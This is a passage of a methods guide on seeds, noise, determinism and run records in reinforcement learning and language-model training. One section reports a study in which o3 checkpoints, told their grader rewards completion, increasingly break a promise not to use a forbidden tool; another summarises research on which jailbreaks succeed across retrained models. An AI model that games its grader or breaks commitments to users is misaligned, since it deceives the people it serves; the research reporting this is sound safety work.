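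If the true difference is zero, an equivalence test needs about 17(σ/δ)² runs per setting for 80% power, or about 25 in this example. Showing that an effect is smaller than δ therefore takes about as many runs as detecting an effect of size δ. If the only concern is that a change makes the system more dangerous, only one of the two tests is necessary, and the factor of 17 falls to about 12.

The margin has to be fixed before the results are in, since otherwise it is easy to pick one just wide enough for the method to pass. It should also be in meaningful units, such as vases per session or distance from the cost limit. A margin of half a standard deviation would let a noisier training method pass with a larger increase in harm.

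*Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a question researchers had long disagreed about: whether DDPG explores better when its random noise is correlated from one step to the next. The paper compares correlated and uncorrelated noise on 28 tasks, with 30 runs per task for each. It concludes that the difference would not be meaningful even at the ends of the confidence intervals, and that more runs would be unlikely to change this. Stating a margin in advance would turn the same argument into a formal equivalence test.

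### Why the best setting looks better than it is

Reporting the best of several settings overstates its score by an amount that depends on the number of settings and runs. With ten equally good settings and three runs each, every average has a standard error of σ/√3, or 0.58σ, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The largest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best setting appears 1.54 × 0.58σ ≈ 0.9σ better than it is. If σ equals the overall spread in CRAX, this bias is about 16% of the average score. Halving it takes 12 runs per setting instead of three.

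Safety sweeps often pick the setting with the highest measured reward among those whose measured cost is under the limit. A setting whose true cost is exactly at the limit passes about half the time. Because the sweep selects on both measures, the winner's measured reward will tend to be higher than its true reward, and its measured cost lower than its true cost.

The remedy is to test the chosen setting on fresh seeds. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu measured how much difference this makes by running automatic tuning methods on Acrobot, a task in which a two-jointed arm has to swing itself upwards. One method, tuning on a single seed, found settings that scored 71 on that seed and 341 on ten new ones, where lower is better. This gap is far larger than the calculation above would suggest. Some settings work well on a few seeds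 and fail on most others, and a tuner that tests only a few seeds can select one of these.

Tuning on more seeds did not reliably improve scores on new seeds. With random search, which tries settings at random, the score improved from 137 with one tuning seed to 99 with three, but worsened to 117 with five. With the first method, it worsened from 341 with one tuning seed to 465 with five. Methods therefore still need to be tested on new seeds, even when they are tuned on several. The paper recommends reporting both the tuning and test seeds, and testing every method in a comparison on the same new seeds. Otherwise, one method may look better than the others only because its tuning seeds were lucky.

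Fresh seeds give an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting, but Patterson and colleagues point out in their guide to experimental design that another setting may be better. A hundred fresh runs can give a very narrow interval around a setting that scored highest by luck. To measure this uncertainty without further training, they suggest drawing from each setting's existing runs at random with repeats, recalculating the averages and noting which setting wins. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often each setting wins and how much the winning score varies. If three settings each win about a third of the time, the sweep has not shown which one is best.

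The 2024 paper shows how often such choices lead to false conclusions. Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms 250 times at every setting on six small tasks, which gave them a reliable ranking. They then simulated 10,000 papers that tuned and compared the algorithms with far fewer runs. On Cliff World, the ranking was wrong in 54% of the simulated papers with three runs per setting, 19% with ten and 14% with 30. On Cartpole, the easiest task, it was wrong in 7% with three runs and none with ten.

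### When sharing seeds across settings helps

Researchers often run the same seeds at every setting and compare results seed by seed. If seed 7 gives the robot a difficult apartment, it does so at every λ, and subtracting one score from the other removes some of that bad luck. The variance of the difference between two runs, A and B, is

Var(A − B) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between scores that share a seed. If ρ is 0.5, the variance halves and the comparison needs about half as many seeds. The power formula becomes 16(1 − ρ)(σ/δ)². Patterson and colleagues give an example with two algorithms on a task called Mountain Car. Plotted separately, their early learning curves were nearly indistinguishable, but a plot of the paired differences gave a clearer picture.

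If ρ is zero, pairing has no benefit and makes the comparison slightly less sensitive. Five pairs give only five differences for estimating the spread, so the critical value of t is 2.78, compared with 2.31 when the ten runs are treated as separate. A negative ρ makes the comparison noisier.

Long training tends to push ρ towards zero. Two runs with seed 7 may start with the same network weights and dirt in the same places, but one has λ = 1 and the other λ = 5. After the first penalty, the cascading effect that Nagarajan and colleagues described begins. The same random numbers then apply to different situations, and after enough steps the two runs may be no more alike than runs with different seeds. Separate random number generators for agent and environment delay this but can't prevent it. Pairing is more likely to last when training is short, the settings are close together, or the seed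 fixes something permanent, such as the apartment's layout.

The correlation ρ between paired final scores across seeds is easy to calculate, but the estimate is rough. With ten pairs and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. It is therefore safer to plan the number of runs as if ρ were zero and treat any reduction in noise as a bonus. Researchers should also choose between a paired and an unpaired analysis before seeing the results, for the same reason that they should choose the margin beforehand.

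Sharing test episodes is a more dependable form of pairing. If every trained policy starts its tests from the same 128 positions, differences in difficulty between positions largely cancel out, however long training lasted. This reduces only the noise in testing, so the comparison still needs enough training runs.

### More seeds or more settings

With a budget of 40 runs, a researcher could test four values of λ with ten seeds each or eight values with five. Which is better depends on the claim. Showing that two particular values differ requires many seeds at those two. If the researcher can reasonably assume that cost changes smoothly with λ, all 40 runs can contribute to one fitted curve, so having fewer seeds at each value does little harm. A sudden switch, like the one at λ = 0.5 in the constructed example, is easier to locate with more values. Studying rare failures requires many runs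 at the same setting.

The budget for extra seeds could also go to varying parameters that the sweep holds fixed. For example, PPO, the algorithm behind most of the methods in CRAX, has a clip parameter that limits how far each update can change the policy. In a smaller CRAX sweep with three seeds per setting, lowering this parameter from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods on Point Push from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS, while their costs stayed near 25. Three seeds were enough to show an effect this large, and running more seeds at 0.3 would not have revealed it.

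Other results from the same sweeps are much less certain. The P3O method raises its penalty weight when the cost is over the limit. On Reacher Reach, starting weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 gave rewards of 66.5, 31.4 and 76.5. The dip at 0.01 is hard to explain, and this is one of the two tasks where three seeds understated the spread. In the main results, which used ten seeds, a starting weight of 0.01 gave a reward of 98.6. Every method in the sweep scored higher on this task in the main results, so seeds probably don't explain the whole difference, but the three-seed figures are weak evidence that the starting weight matters.

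In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White propose a way to judge how much tuning an algorithm needs. They put scores from different tasks on a common scale and calculate two averages, one using the best setting for each task and the other using the single setting that does best across all tasks. The algorithm's sensitivity is the difference between them. They tested PPO and six variants at 625 settings on five tasks, with 200 runs each, or over 4.3 million runs in total. Three of the variants rescale PPO's estimates of how good each action was. These variants raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity.

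In a safety sweep, penalty weights (λ) can take the place of tasks. If one learning rate does nearly as well as the best one at every λ, the researcher can fix it and use the budget for more seeds. Otherwise, the researcher has to tune the learning rate separately for each λ.

Measuring sensitivity also takes many seeds, because selection bias affects it too. If all 625 settings were equally good on all five tasks, the true sensitivity would be zero. But the measured sensitivity would be about one standard deviation with three runs per setting, and about 0.12 standard deviations with 200, because picking a winner separately for each task benefits more from luck than picking one winner overall. Adkins and colleagues also left out settings that broke down in more than 10% of runs, and averaged only the successful runs of the rest, which would hide failures in a safety sweep.

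A two-stage design is often a good compromise. With 120 runs and ten values of λ, an even split gives 12 seeds per value, enough to detect differences of about 1.2σ. Alternatively, the researcher can use 30 runs for a first pass with three seeds per value, then run 30 new seeds at each of three values. This can detect differences of about 0.7σ among those three, but leaves the researcher knowing little about the other seven. The three should include λ = 0 or another control chosen in advance, because a first pass with three seeds can easily discard a good setting. The 2024 paper by Patterson and colleagues uses a similar design, with three runs per setting on each task to choose one setting for all tasks, and many more runs to evaluate it. In their simulations with 250 evaluation runs per task, all 10,000 trials ranked the four algorithms correctly overall, although rankings on individual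 tasks were less consistent. Such designs are impractical for most language-model training, where even a second run of the same setting can be expensive.

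## Why the same seed can give a different run, and what to record

A seed fixes the random choices in a run but not the rounding errors in its arithmetic. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model twice with the same seed, data and settings. The losses, which measure the error that training reduces, matched for the first two steps and differed from the third step onward. This was a side check in a study of whether a model trained again on the same data would fail on the same jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

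### How alike the repeated models were

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models that covers 25 data recipes (ways of selecting pretraining text), with three pretraining seeds for each recipe. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models of a billion parameters each. The safety training used example answers, including refusals, and then pairs of better and worse answers, but no reinforcement learning.

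The pretraining seed determined the starting weights and the order of the data, while the post-training seed determined only the order of the examples. Nothing else in training was deliberately random, so any other variation came from the hardware and software.

Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automatic judge recorded how often the model failed to refuse each prompt. The team then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. A correlation of 1 means the pattern of failures across prompts is the same in both models.

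| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.985 |
| A pretraining seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| A data recipe, but different pretraining seeds | 0.814 |
| Neither data recipe nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

The first three rows are for the main data recipe, and the last is an average over all 25 recipes. For the second row, Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice, from starting weights identical to the original's. Sharing a seed raised the correlation by only 0.03. On harmless prompts, the average correlation was lower for models that shared a seed (0.819) than for those with different seeds (0.851). These figures may not hold for other runs, because the team repeated only one of the 75. An ordinary quality check would have missed the difference between the repeated runs and the original,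 because they predicted unseen text about equally well.

Models pretrained with different seeds differed enough to change the conclusions of a safety test. The same attack template, out of 91, was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data recipe. The automatic judge overcounted failures to refuse, giving an average rate of 53% where human labels implied about 28%. However, human labels on four of the models also showed closer agreement between those that shared a pretraining run.

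When the team repeated the last stage of post-training with the same seed, the losses separated at the third step, but the two models correlated at 0.997 and their refusal rates on each set of prompts differed by at most 1.6 percentage points. An early split in the losses is therefore a poor guide to how much the final behaviour will differ. Post-training makes a fairly small change to a model that both runs share, whereas pretraining starts from random weights and here lasted 69,369 steps. Reinforcement learning on an existing language model is probably closer to post-training, and training a robot's policy from scratch is probably closer to pretraining.

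### From a rounding error to a different policy

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add several numbers can change the total. The bfloat16 format, common in language-model training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258. Many GPU programs keep their running totals in a 32-bit format, where the same thing happens at 16,777,216.

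Each number in a neural network's output depends on sums of thousands of products. A kernel, which is a GPU program for one operation such as matrix multiplication, splits each sum into parts, then combines them. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists what can change the order of the additions: the timing of parallel threads, the kernel's block size, the number of requests in a batch, the number of GPUs that share a multiplication, and the GPU model. Batch size is easy to overlook because a server groups whatever requests are waiting, so the same prompt may run alone one minute and with 30 others the next.

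Chang and colleagues measured how quickly the errors grow. After one step of pretraining with the same seed, at least 93 of the model's 99 weight arrays already differed between runs, by about 2.5 millionths of the size of the weights. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%, nearly 8,000 times larger. The printed loss, rounded to four digits, did not differ until between steps 7 and 26. Matching logs are therefore weak evidence that two runs are identical, and comparing the weights themselves is safer.

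Both runs in that experiment read the same text, but in reinforcement learning a rounding error can also set off the cascading effect that Nagarajan and colleagues described. Suppose a model writes "yes" if a random draw is below the probability of "yes", and otherwise writes "no". If the draw is 0.6, a run that calculates a probability of 0.6000001 writes "yes", while one that calculates 0.5999999 writes "no". Every later token depends on that word, so the rest of the episode differs too, and perhaps only one of the two answers earns a reward. The next update then changes the weights differently in each run.

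### Mixture-of-experts models and mismatched probabilities

A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. If two experts have almost the same router score, a rounding error can change which one the router selects. The token then passes through different weights, which can cause a change far larger than the original error.

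Reinforcement learning on language models usually uses one program to generate answers quickly and another to calculate the updates. Both hold the same weights, but they use different kernels and often divide the work among GPUs differently. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the two programs' results differ in a mixture-of-experts model. Ma and colleagues generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with the first program and passed them through the second. About 10% of the routers selected different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities, a measure of how much they differ, was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a model without experts.

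The mismatch matters because the update assumes that the answers came from the policy it is changing. In the simplest algorithm, the update is proportional to the average of

R(a) × ∇log π_train(a), with a drawn from π_sample,

where R(a) is the reward for token a. If the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the training program gives it 0.4, the token appears in the data 25% more often than the update assumes. Enough errors of this kind can make training collapse. Ma and colleagues recorded the experts selected during sampling and reused those choices in training. This halved the divergence, prevented the collapses they had seen, and slowed training by 3.45%.

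### What deterministic inference achieves and costs

Deterministic inference means that a model gives identical results for the same prompt and sampling seed, whatever else the server is doing. One way to achieve it is to write kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, did this in 2025 and got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, with an overhead of about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

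Making one request deterministic can also slow the others in its batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of 11 needed a deterministic answer, total throughput fell by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. LLM-42 generates all text at normal speed, then checks the output of the requests that need determinism and redoes any part that fails. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels and controls the shape of each batch, which gave 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape.

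Kernels whose results don't depend on batch size can still give different results when the number of GPUs changes. Zhang and colleagues solved this by adding numbers in a fixed, tree-shaped order. With four partial sums, the order is always (a + b) + (c + d). One GPU can compute the whole sum, or two GPUs can each compute one bracket, and the result is the same. With these kernels, the sampling and training programs gave exactly the same probabilities.

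A setting labelled "deterministic" still needs testing. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, while varying the batch, how the prompt was divided and whether stored results were used. With the Llama 3.1 8B model, outputs from vLLM's deterministic mode matched in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, the deterministic modes of both programs produced mismatches in every category.

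One of these categories, which is especially close to reinforcement learning, compares probabilities calculated while the model writes an answer, one token at a time, with those calculated afterwards from the whole text. One deterministic configuration of SGLang passed every batch test on Llama but matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons of this kind. Vosti, the program that Qin and colleagues built, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It was faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

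### When exact repetition is worth the cost

Exact repetition makes it much easier to trace a change in results to its cause. Suppose a researcher rewrites the logging code and trains for 50 steps with the old and new versions. In a deterministic set-up, the final weights should be identical. If they differ, the new code has affected training, perhaps by drawing a random number.

Without determinism, the researcher has to decide how much difference between runs to tolerate. When Chang and colleagues tested faster ways to divide training among GPUs, they accepted a method if its loss at every step differed from the reference loss by at most 1.25 times the largest gap between two reference runs with the same seed. This limit ruled out a method whose losses were higher than the reference on 44 of 48 steps. But four of six runs also failed when two training jobs ran at once on the same GPUs,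 which in principle doesn't change either job's calculations. They could not tell whether sharing the GPUs had affected training or whether the limit was too low because it came from a single pair of reference runs.

A repeatable run can still be unrepresentative, as the drone experiment showed. Chang and colleagues compared the average failure rates of two data recipes using one model from each. In 23.4% of these comparisons, the ranking was the reverse of the one based on all six models per recipe. Exactly repeating the two runs in one of those comparisons would give the same wrong ranking every time.

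Exact repetition also tells a researcher less about the effect of a safety parameter than it seems to. Chang and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers in which changing one bit of one starting weight produced about as much spread in final performance as any other source of randomness. Raising λ from 1 to 1.001 disturbs training in a similar way. In a deterministic set-up, the researcher can be sure that the change in λ caused the difference between the two runs, but a meaningless disturbance might have caused a difference just as large. The researcher needs more seeds to find out whether the cost tends to fall as λ rises.

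Determinism also uses computing time that could go to running those seeds. If generating answers took all the training time, a 34% overhead would leave time for about 30 runs instead of 40. For most sweeps, it makes sense to use deterministic mode for debugging and short tests, and normal mode for the main runs.

### Keeping track of seeds

Each source of randomness should have its own generator and its own saved seed.

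| Seed | What it fixes | Why it should be separate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The network's starting weights | A larger network draws more numbers, which would shift every later draw |
| Environment | Starting states and chance events | Every setting can face the same apartments |
| Sampling | The policy's random actions or tokens | Changes in exploration do not alter the environment |
| Data order | The order of prompts, examples or stored experience | Researchers can vary it while keeping the weights fixed |
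| Evaluation | Test episodes and the answers sampled in them | Testing more often does not change training |

DataDecide used the same seed for starting weights and data order, so their effects could not be separated using its released models. Chang and colleagues therefore trained two more models, each combining the starting weights from one run with the data order from another. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference to which jailbreaks worked.

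A simple rule can generate the seeds, such as 1007 for weights and 2007 for the environment in run 7, but the run should save the seeds themselves in case the rule changes. When a server handles many episodes at once, each episode needs its own sampling seed. Otherwise, its random numbers depend on which other episodes finish first. Resuming a stopped run also requires the saved state of every random number generator, because restarting from the seeds would repeat the early draws.

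Saving the starting weights, or at least a hash of them, lets researchers check the seeds later. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anything in the file changes. Chang and colleagues could confirm which seed had produced each released model they checked because DataDecide had published the weights from before the first training step.

### The run record

A run record is a file saved with each run that lists its configuration, seeds, code, software versions and hardware. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives a template based on failures in Verma's own projects, which mostly used one to eight GPUs. The book is one practitioner's report, so it shows that these failures happen but not how common they are.

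| What to record | What it can explain later |
|---|---|
| Exact revision of the starting model | Two models with the same name and different weights |
| Versions of the training and sampling libraries and of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software | A result that changes after an upgrade |
| Kernel flags and the full launch command | Different arithmetic or a different sampling method |
| Hashes of the tokenizer and the template that formats each conversation | Training and test prompts that differ without anyone noticing |
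| How the loss averages over tokens; the type and weight of the KL penalty | Different results from algorithms with the same name |
| Number format of each copy of the model | A sampling program that no longer matches the training program |
| Hash of the evaluation script, with the raw results | A score that changes because the scoring did |

Verma's example file has one list of seeds and no field for the hardware. A more complete record would also include the separate seeds, the GPU model and count, the batch sizes and any determinism settings, since all can change the arithmetic.

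The information in the first row of the table would have helped Chang and colleagues, who tried to reproduce a published model to check their post-training. They started from the weights named on the model's information page, but their result correlated with the published one at only 0.811, while two of their own runs with different seeds correlated at 0.933. They compared weights and found that the published model had started from a different branch of the same repository. Starting from that branch raised the correlation to 0.949.

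Verma reports a number that failed to reproduce because a library had changed, though the difference at first looked like variation between seeds. Verma also describes a case involving speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. With the same two models, the acceptance rate was 0.283 in the first test and 0.0005 in a later test on a newer version of SGLang, with no error message. Verma had not kept all the launch options from the first test, so the new version may not be the only cause. With a complete run record, Verma could have tested this directly by running the old options on the new version.

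The record should contain what the code used, which may differ from what the researcher planned. Verma planned one experiment with a 4-bit number format called NVFP4, but the available GPUs did not support it, so the run used another format, NF4. The files were still labeled NVFP4. The same kind of error occurs when a penalty weight never reaches the training code.

Verma also withdrew a claim that rested on a single seed, but the book gives conflicting accounts of which one. According to one chapter, the mistake was claiming that NF4 matched the 16-bit format in quality. According to a later chapter, NF4 does match it, and the mistake was claiming a 6.7-point advantage for the 16-bit format on a mathematics test. On that test, four seeds gave averages of 0.525 for NF4 and 0.500 for the 16-bit format, with standard deviations of 0.029 and 0.085. These figures would be compatible with a true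 difference of ten points in either direction, so on this test the data establish neither claim. Verma recommends marking a withdrawn claim openly instead of deleting it. Linking each claim to its run records would have prevented the confusion.

### What saved checkpoints can answer later

Checkpoints let researchers study questions that nobody had in mind during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They studied whether the model increasingly did what it believed its grader would reward, even when its users or developers wanted something else.

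*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task in which the model had to promise not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise. For an early checkpoint, the copy whose documents said the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

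A larger test used four checkpoints and harmless preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Across checkpoints, the average gap grew in pairs that included the grader and changed little in the others. Later checkpoints are therefore less likely to have simply learned the documents better, since that should have widened the other gaps too.

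Tests like these need the original checkpoints and enough information to interpret them. Some of the smaller DataDecide models trained longer than planned, which may have changed their learning rate at the checkpoint Chang and colleagues used. They could not check whether it had, because the release did not include the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that updates the weights. Saving the learning rate and step number with each checkpoint takes almost no space.

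The four o3 checkpoints come from one training run, so they are not independent. If the model came to favour the grader partly by chance early on, every later checkpoint would inherit the tendency. Højmark and colleagues calculated a probability of 1.000 that the average gap had grown in each pair with the grader. That figure accounts for the limited number of test answers, but not for variation between training runs. A single run also can't separate the effect of more reinforcement learning from the effects of other changes during training, such as a different mix of tasks. That would take further runs in which only the amount or type of reinforcement learning differed.

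## Measuring run-to-run noise when each training run is expensive

Some language-model runs take too much compute to repeat at every setting. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 32 billion weights to solve programming problems, and one run took 256 GPUs about 44 hours, or roughly 11,000 GPU-hours. Ten runs at each of its six settings would have taken about 680,000 GPU-hours. Researchers often compromise by repeating one setting a few times to measure the run-to-run noise, which is the spread of results among runs with the same settings. They then judge single runs at the other settings against that spread.

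### Borrowing the spread from one setting

If repeated runs at one setting have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two single runs at other settings should have a standard deviation of s√2. With s = 3 points, chance alone would often produce differences of up to about 8 points. This assumes that the spread is similar at every setting and that a few runs are enough to estimate it.

The first assumption fails near a threshold where a behaviour switches on. Suppose the box-carrying robot from the constructed example always breaks two vases at λ = 0.1 and none at λ = 2, but finds the detour in half of its runs at λ = 0.6. The standard deviation is then 0 at both ends and 1 vase in the middle. A researcher who repeats only λ = 0.1 will see no noise and trust a single run at 0.6, which could show either two broken vases or none. One who repeats only λ = 0.6 will expect chance differences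 of up to 2.8 vases at every λ, and may dismiss the real drop from two vases to none.

A pooled estimate combines the spreads from several settings. If setting i has nᵢ runs with standard deviation sᵢ, then

s²(pooled) = Σ(nᵢ − 1)sᵢ² / Σ(nᵢ − 1).

With 16 runs and eight settings, a researcher could run one setting nine times and the others once, or every setting twice. If the spread is the same at every setting, both designs estimate the noise equally well, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate. Running every setting twice also gives a better average at most settings, and a large gap between the two runs at one setting suggests that the spread is not constant. This check is unreliable, because two runs at λ = 0.6 would agree half the time, so it makes sense to hold back a few runs for wherever the results start to change.

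### One recipe, three seeds

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained language models to reason in Greek using Greek examples, but accuracy barely changed. For several weeks, the researchers blamed the training data, and built five more datasets to fix it. Then they trained a model three times with the same recipe, changing only the seed, which set some of the starting weights and the order of the examples. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so the experiment did not measure noise from reinforcement learning.

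| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The average scores had a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare this with a sampling error of ±3.4 points for a 1,000-question test and describe the training noise as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, it corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.7, and the ratio of the two standard deviations is about 2.5.

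They had attributed earlier differences to better data selection, better datasets and a changed training schedule. All of these differences were smaller than 7.7 points, and the repeated runs invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

The same noise weakens one of their null results. They trained one model on the 15,607 examples rated highest for reasoning structure and another on 15,607 random examples. The models scored 69.5 and 69.0 respectively, and the researchers concluded that data selection does nothing. But each score appears to come from one run. With a standard deviation of 4.4, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 6.2 points, so these results are compatible with a true gain of ten points. The researchers had predicted a gain of more than two points, which this comparison could neither confirm nor rule out.

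One accuracy difference was still statistically significant. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while nine that also went through a second stage with ordinary conversations averaged 66.7. Only about four of the 5,005 ways to divide the 15 scores into groups of six and nine give a gap that large (p = 0.0008). However, the models also used different versions of the training data, and a test that compares models only within the same version has just 16 possible arrangements and gives p = 0.125.

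Repeating training runs doesn't help when every run shares the same measurement error. Kirouane and Petrocheilos checked 12 fine-tuned models, and all of them seemed to have become worse at commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When they asked for only the letter of the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. They also withdrew a claim that a model reasoned 17.5 points worse in Greek than in English, because the English questions had been easier. On matched questions, the language of the reasoning made a difference of only 1.4 points.

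### How far the estimate can carry

Three runs are too few to estimate the noise precisely, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation of 4.4 points goes from 2.3 to 27.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to have a 90% chance of detecting a 6.3-point effect, and about 40 for a 3.2-point effect. For the 6.3-point effect, they would need only about 3 seeds if the true standard deviation were 2.3 points, but about 400 if it were 27.7.

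The standard deviation also hides the fact that two runs in the table nearly agree and the third does much worse. If some runs fail outright, the failure rate matters more than the spread, and three runs are too few to estimate it. All three runs started from the same released model, so the spread doesn't include any noise from pretraining, which Chang and colleagues found to matter more than noise from later stages.

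Each measure needs its own noise estimate. All three models reasoned in Greek almost all the time, and their typical reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words. But the share of answers missing the final line varied by 38 percentage points.

That last figure matters for a later experiment in the same paper, which ran reinforcement learning once with each of four rewards. Accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points under three of the rewards, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos claimed no improvement because the gains were within 7.7 points. They did claim that reinforcement learning had fixed the missing final lines, which fell from 24.1% to 2.5% in one run, but that drop is also smaller than the variation between seeds in the earlier test. Comparing the runs with each other gives better evidence. All three rewards that gave credit for the final line brought the rate down to between 2.5% and 5.6%,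 while random rewards left it at 22.1%. The four runs shared a seed and a starting model, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with new seeds.

### Noise from training, answers and questions

A model's score can vary because it trained differently, because it sampled different answers, or because the test contained different questions. If a setting has n runs, and each trained model takes the same test K times, the variance of the average score is approximately

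σ²(training)/n + σ²(answers)/(nK) + σ²(questions).

Repeating the test on the same trained models reduces only the middle term, the noise from sampling answers. Adding training runs reduces both that term and the first, the variation between runs. The last term shrinks only with more questions, though much of it cancels out when all settings are tested on the same questions. The Greek study had no noise from sampling answers because its models always chose the most probable next token.

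Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the noise from sampling answers. They gave nine models the same mathematics tests 20 times, changing only the seed used to generate answers, and found that scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on small tests such as AIME'24, which has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests of this size.

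Their results can also show how much uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten attempts, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If each attempt had used 30 new questions of the same kind, the standard deviation would have been √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or 8.3 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 7 points from the choice of questions. Averaging ten attempts reduces the noise from sampling answers from 4.8 points to 1.5, but doesn't reduce the 7 points from the choice of questions.

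Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models with the same software and hardware, using ten seeds on the smallest tests. Many reported gains from reinforcement learning shrank or disappeared. The developers of Open-RS, a set of three models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B, had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. In the retest, the three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, barely different from the original's 28.7%. Among the models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B, only DeepScaleR showed robust gains across tests. It scored 37.0% on AIME'24 and 30.3% on AIME'25, compared with the original's 22.3% on AIME'25. Reinforcement learning did produce clear gains in models that had no earlier instruction or reasoning training.

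The shrinkage also came partly from the different test software and sampling settings used in the original papers. Changing the sampling temperature alone could move a score by up to 15 points. The new tests don't measure training noise, because each published model comes from a single training run. The results across ten seeds are good evidence that the released DeepScaleR model is better than the model it started from, but they can't show whether training again with the same method would give a similar gain.

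### Three seeds that were too few, and three that were enough

In *Why2Speak* (2026), Mendi and Bent trained a language model to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. They used two rewards, one based only on whether the decision was correct and another that added a 30% bonus if the model would have decided differently after only part of its reasoning. They hoped the bonus would make the model's decisions depend more on its written reasoning.

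The dependence gap measures how much the model's decision depends on the content of its reasoning. It compares how often the decision changes when neutral filler of the same length replaces all of the reasoning with how often it changes when the first half of the real reasoning is kept. The gap is the first rate minus the second, so a positive gap means that the content of the reasoning influenced the decision. Before training, the rates were 0.403 and 0.277, a gap of 0.126.

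| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | 0.029 | 0.091 |
| Accuracy plus bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | 0.084 | 0.024 |

All six gaps, including the negative one (p = 0.0015), differ significantly from zero in tests that compare decisions on individual conversations. These tests describe only six particular trained models, so Mendi and Bent treat the training run, not the conversation, as the unit of analysis.

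The means differ by 0.056, with a standard error of

√(0.091²/3 + 0.024²/3) ≈ 0.054.

If the two rewards have the same true spread, the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.10 to 0.21, so the bonus may have increased dependence, reduced it or had no effect. With one seed per reward, the result would have depended on which seeds were compared. Of the nine possible pairs, six favour the bonus, two favour accuracy alone and one is a tie, with differences from −0.047 to +0.180. Both means are also below the model's gap of 0.126 before training.

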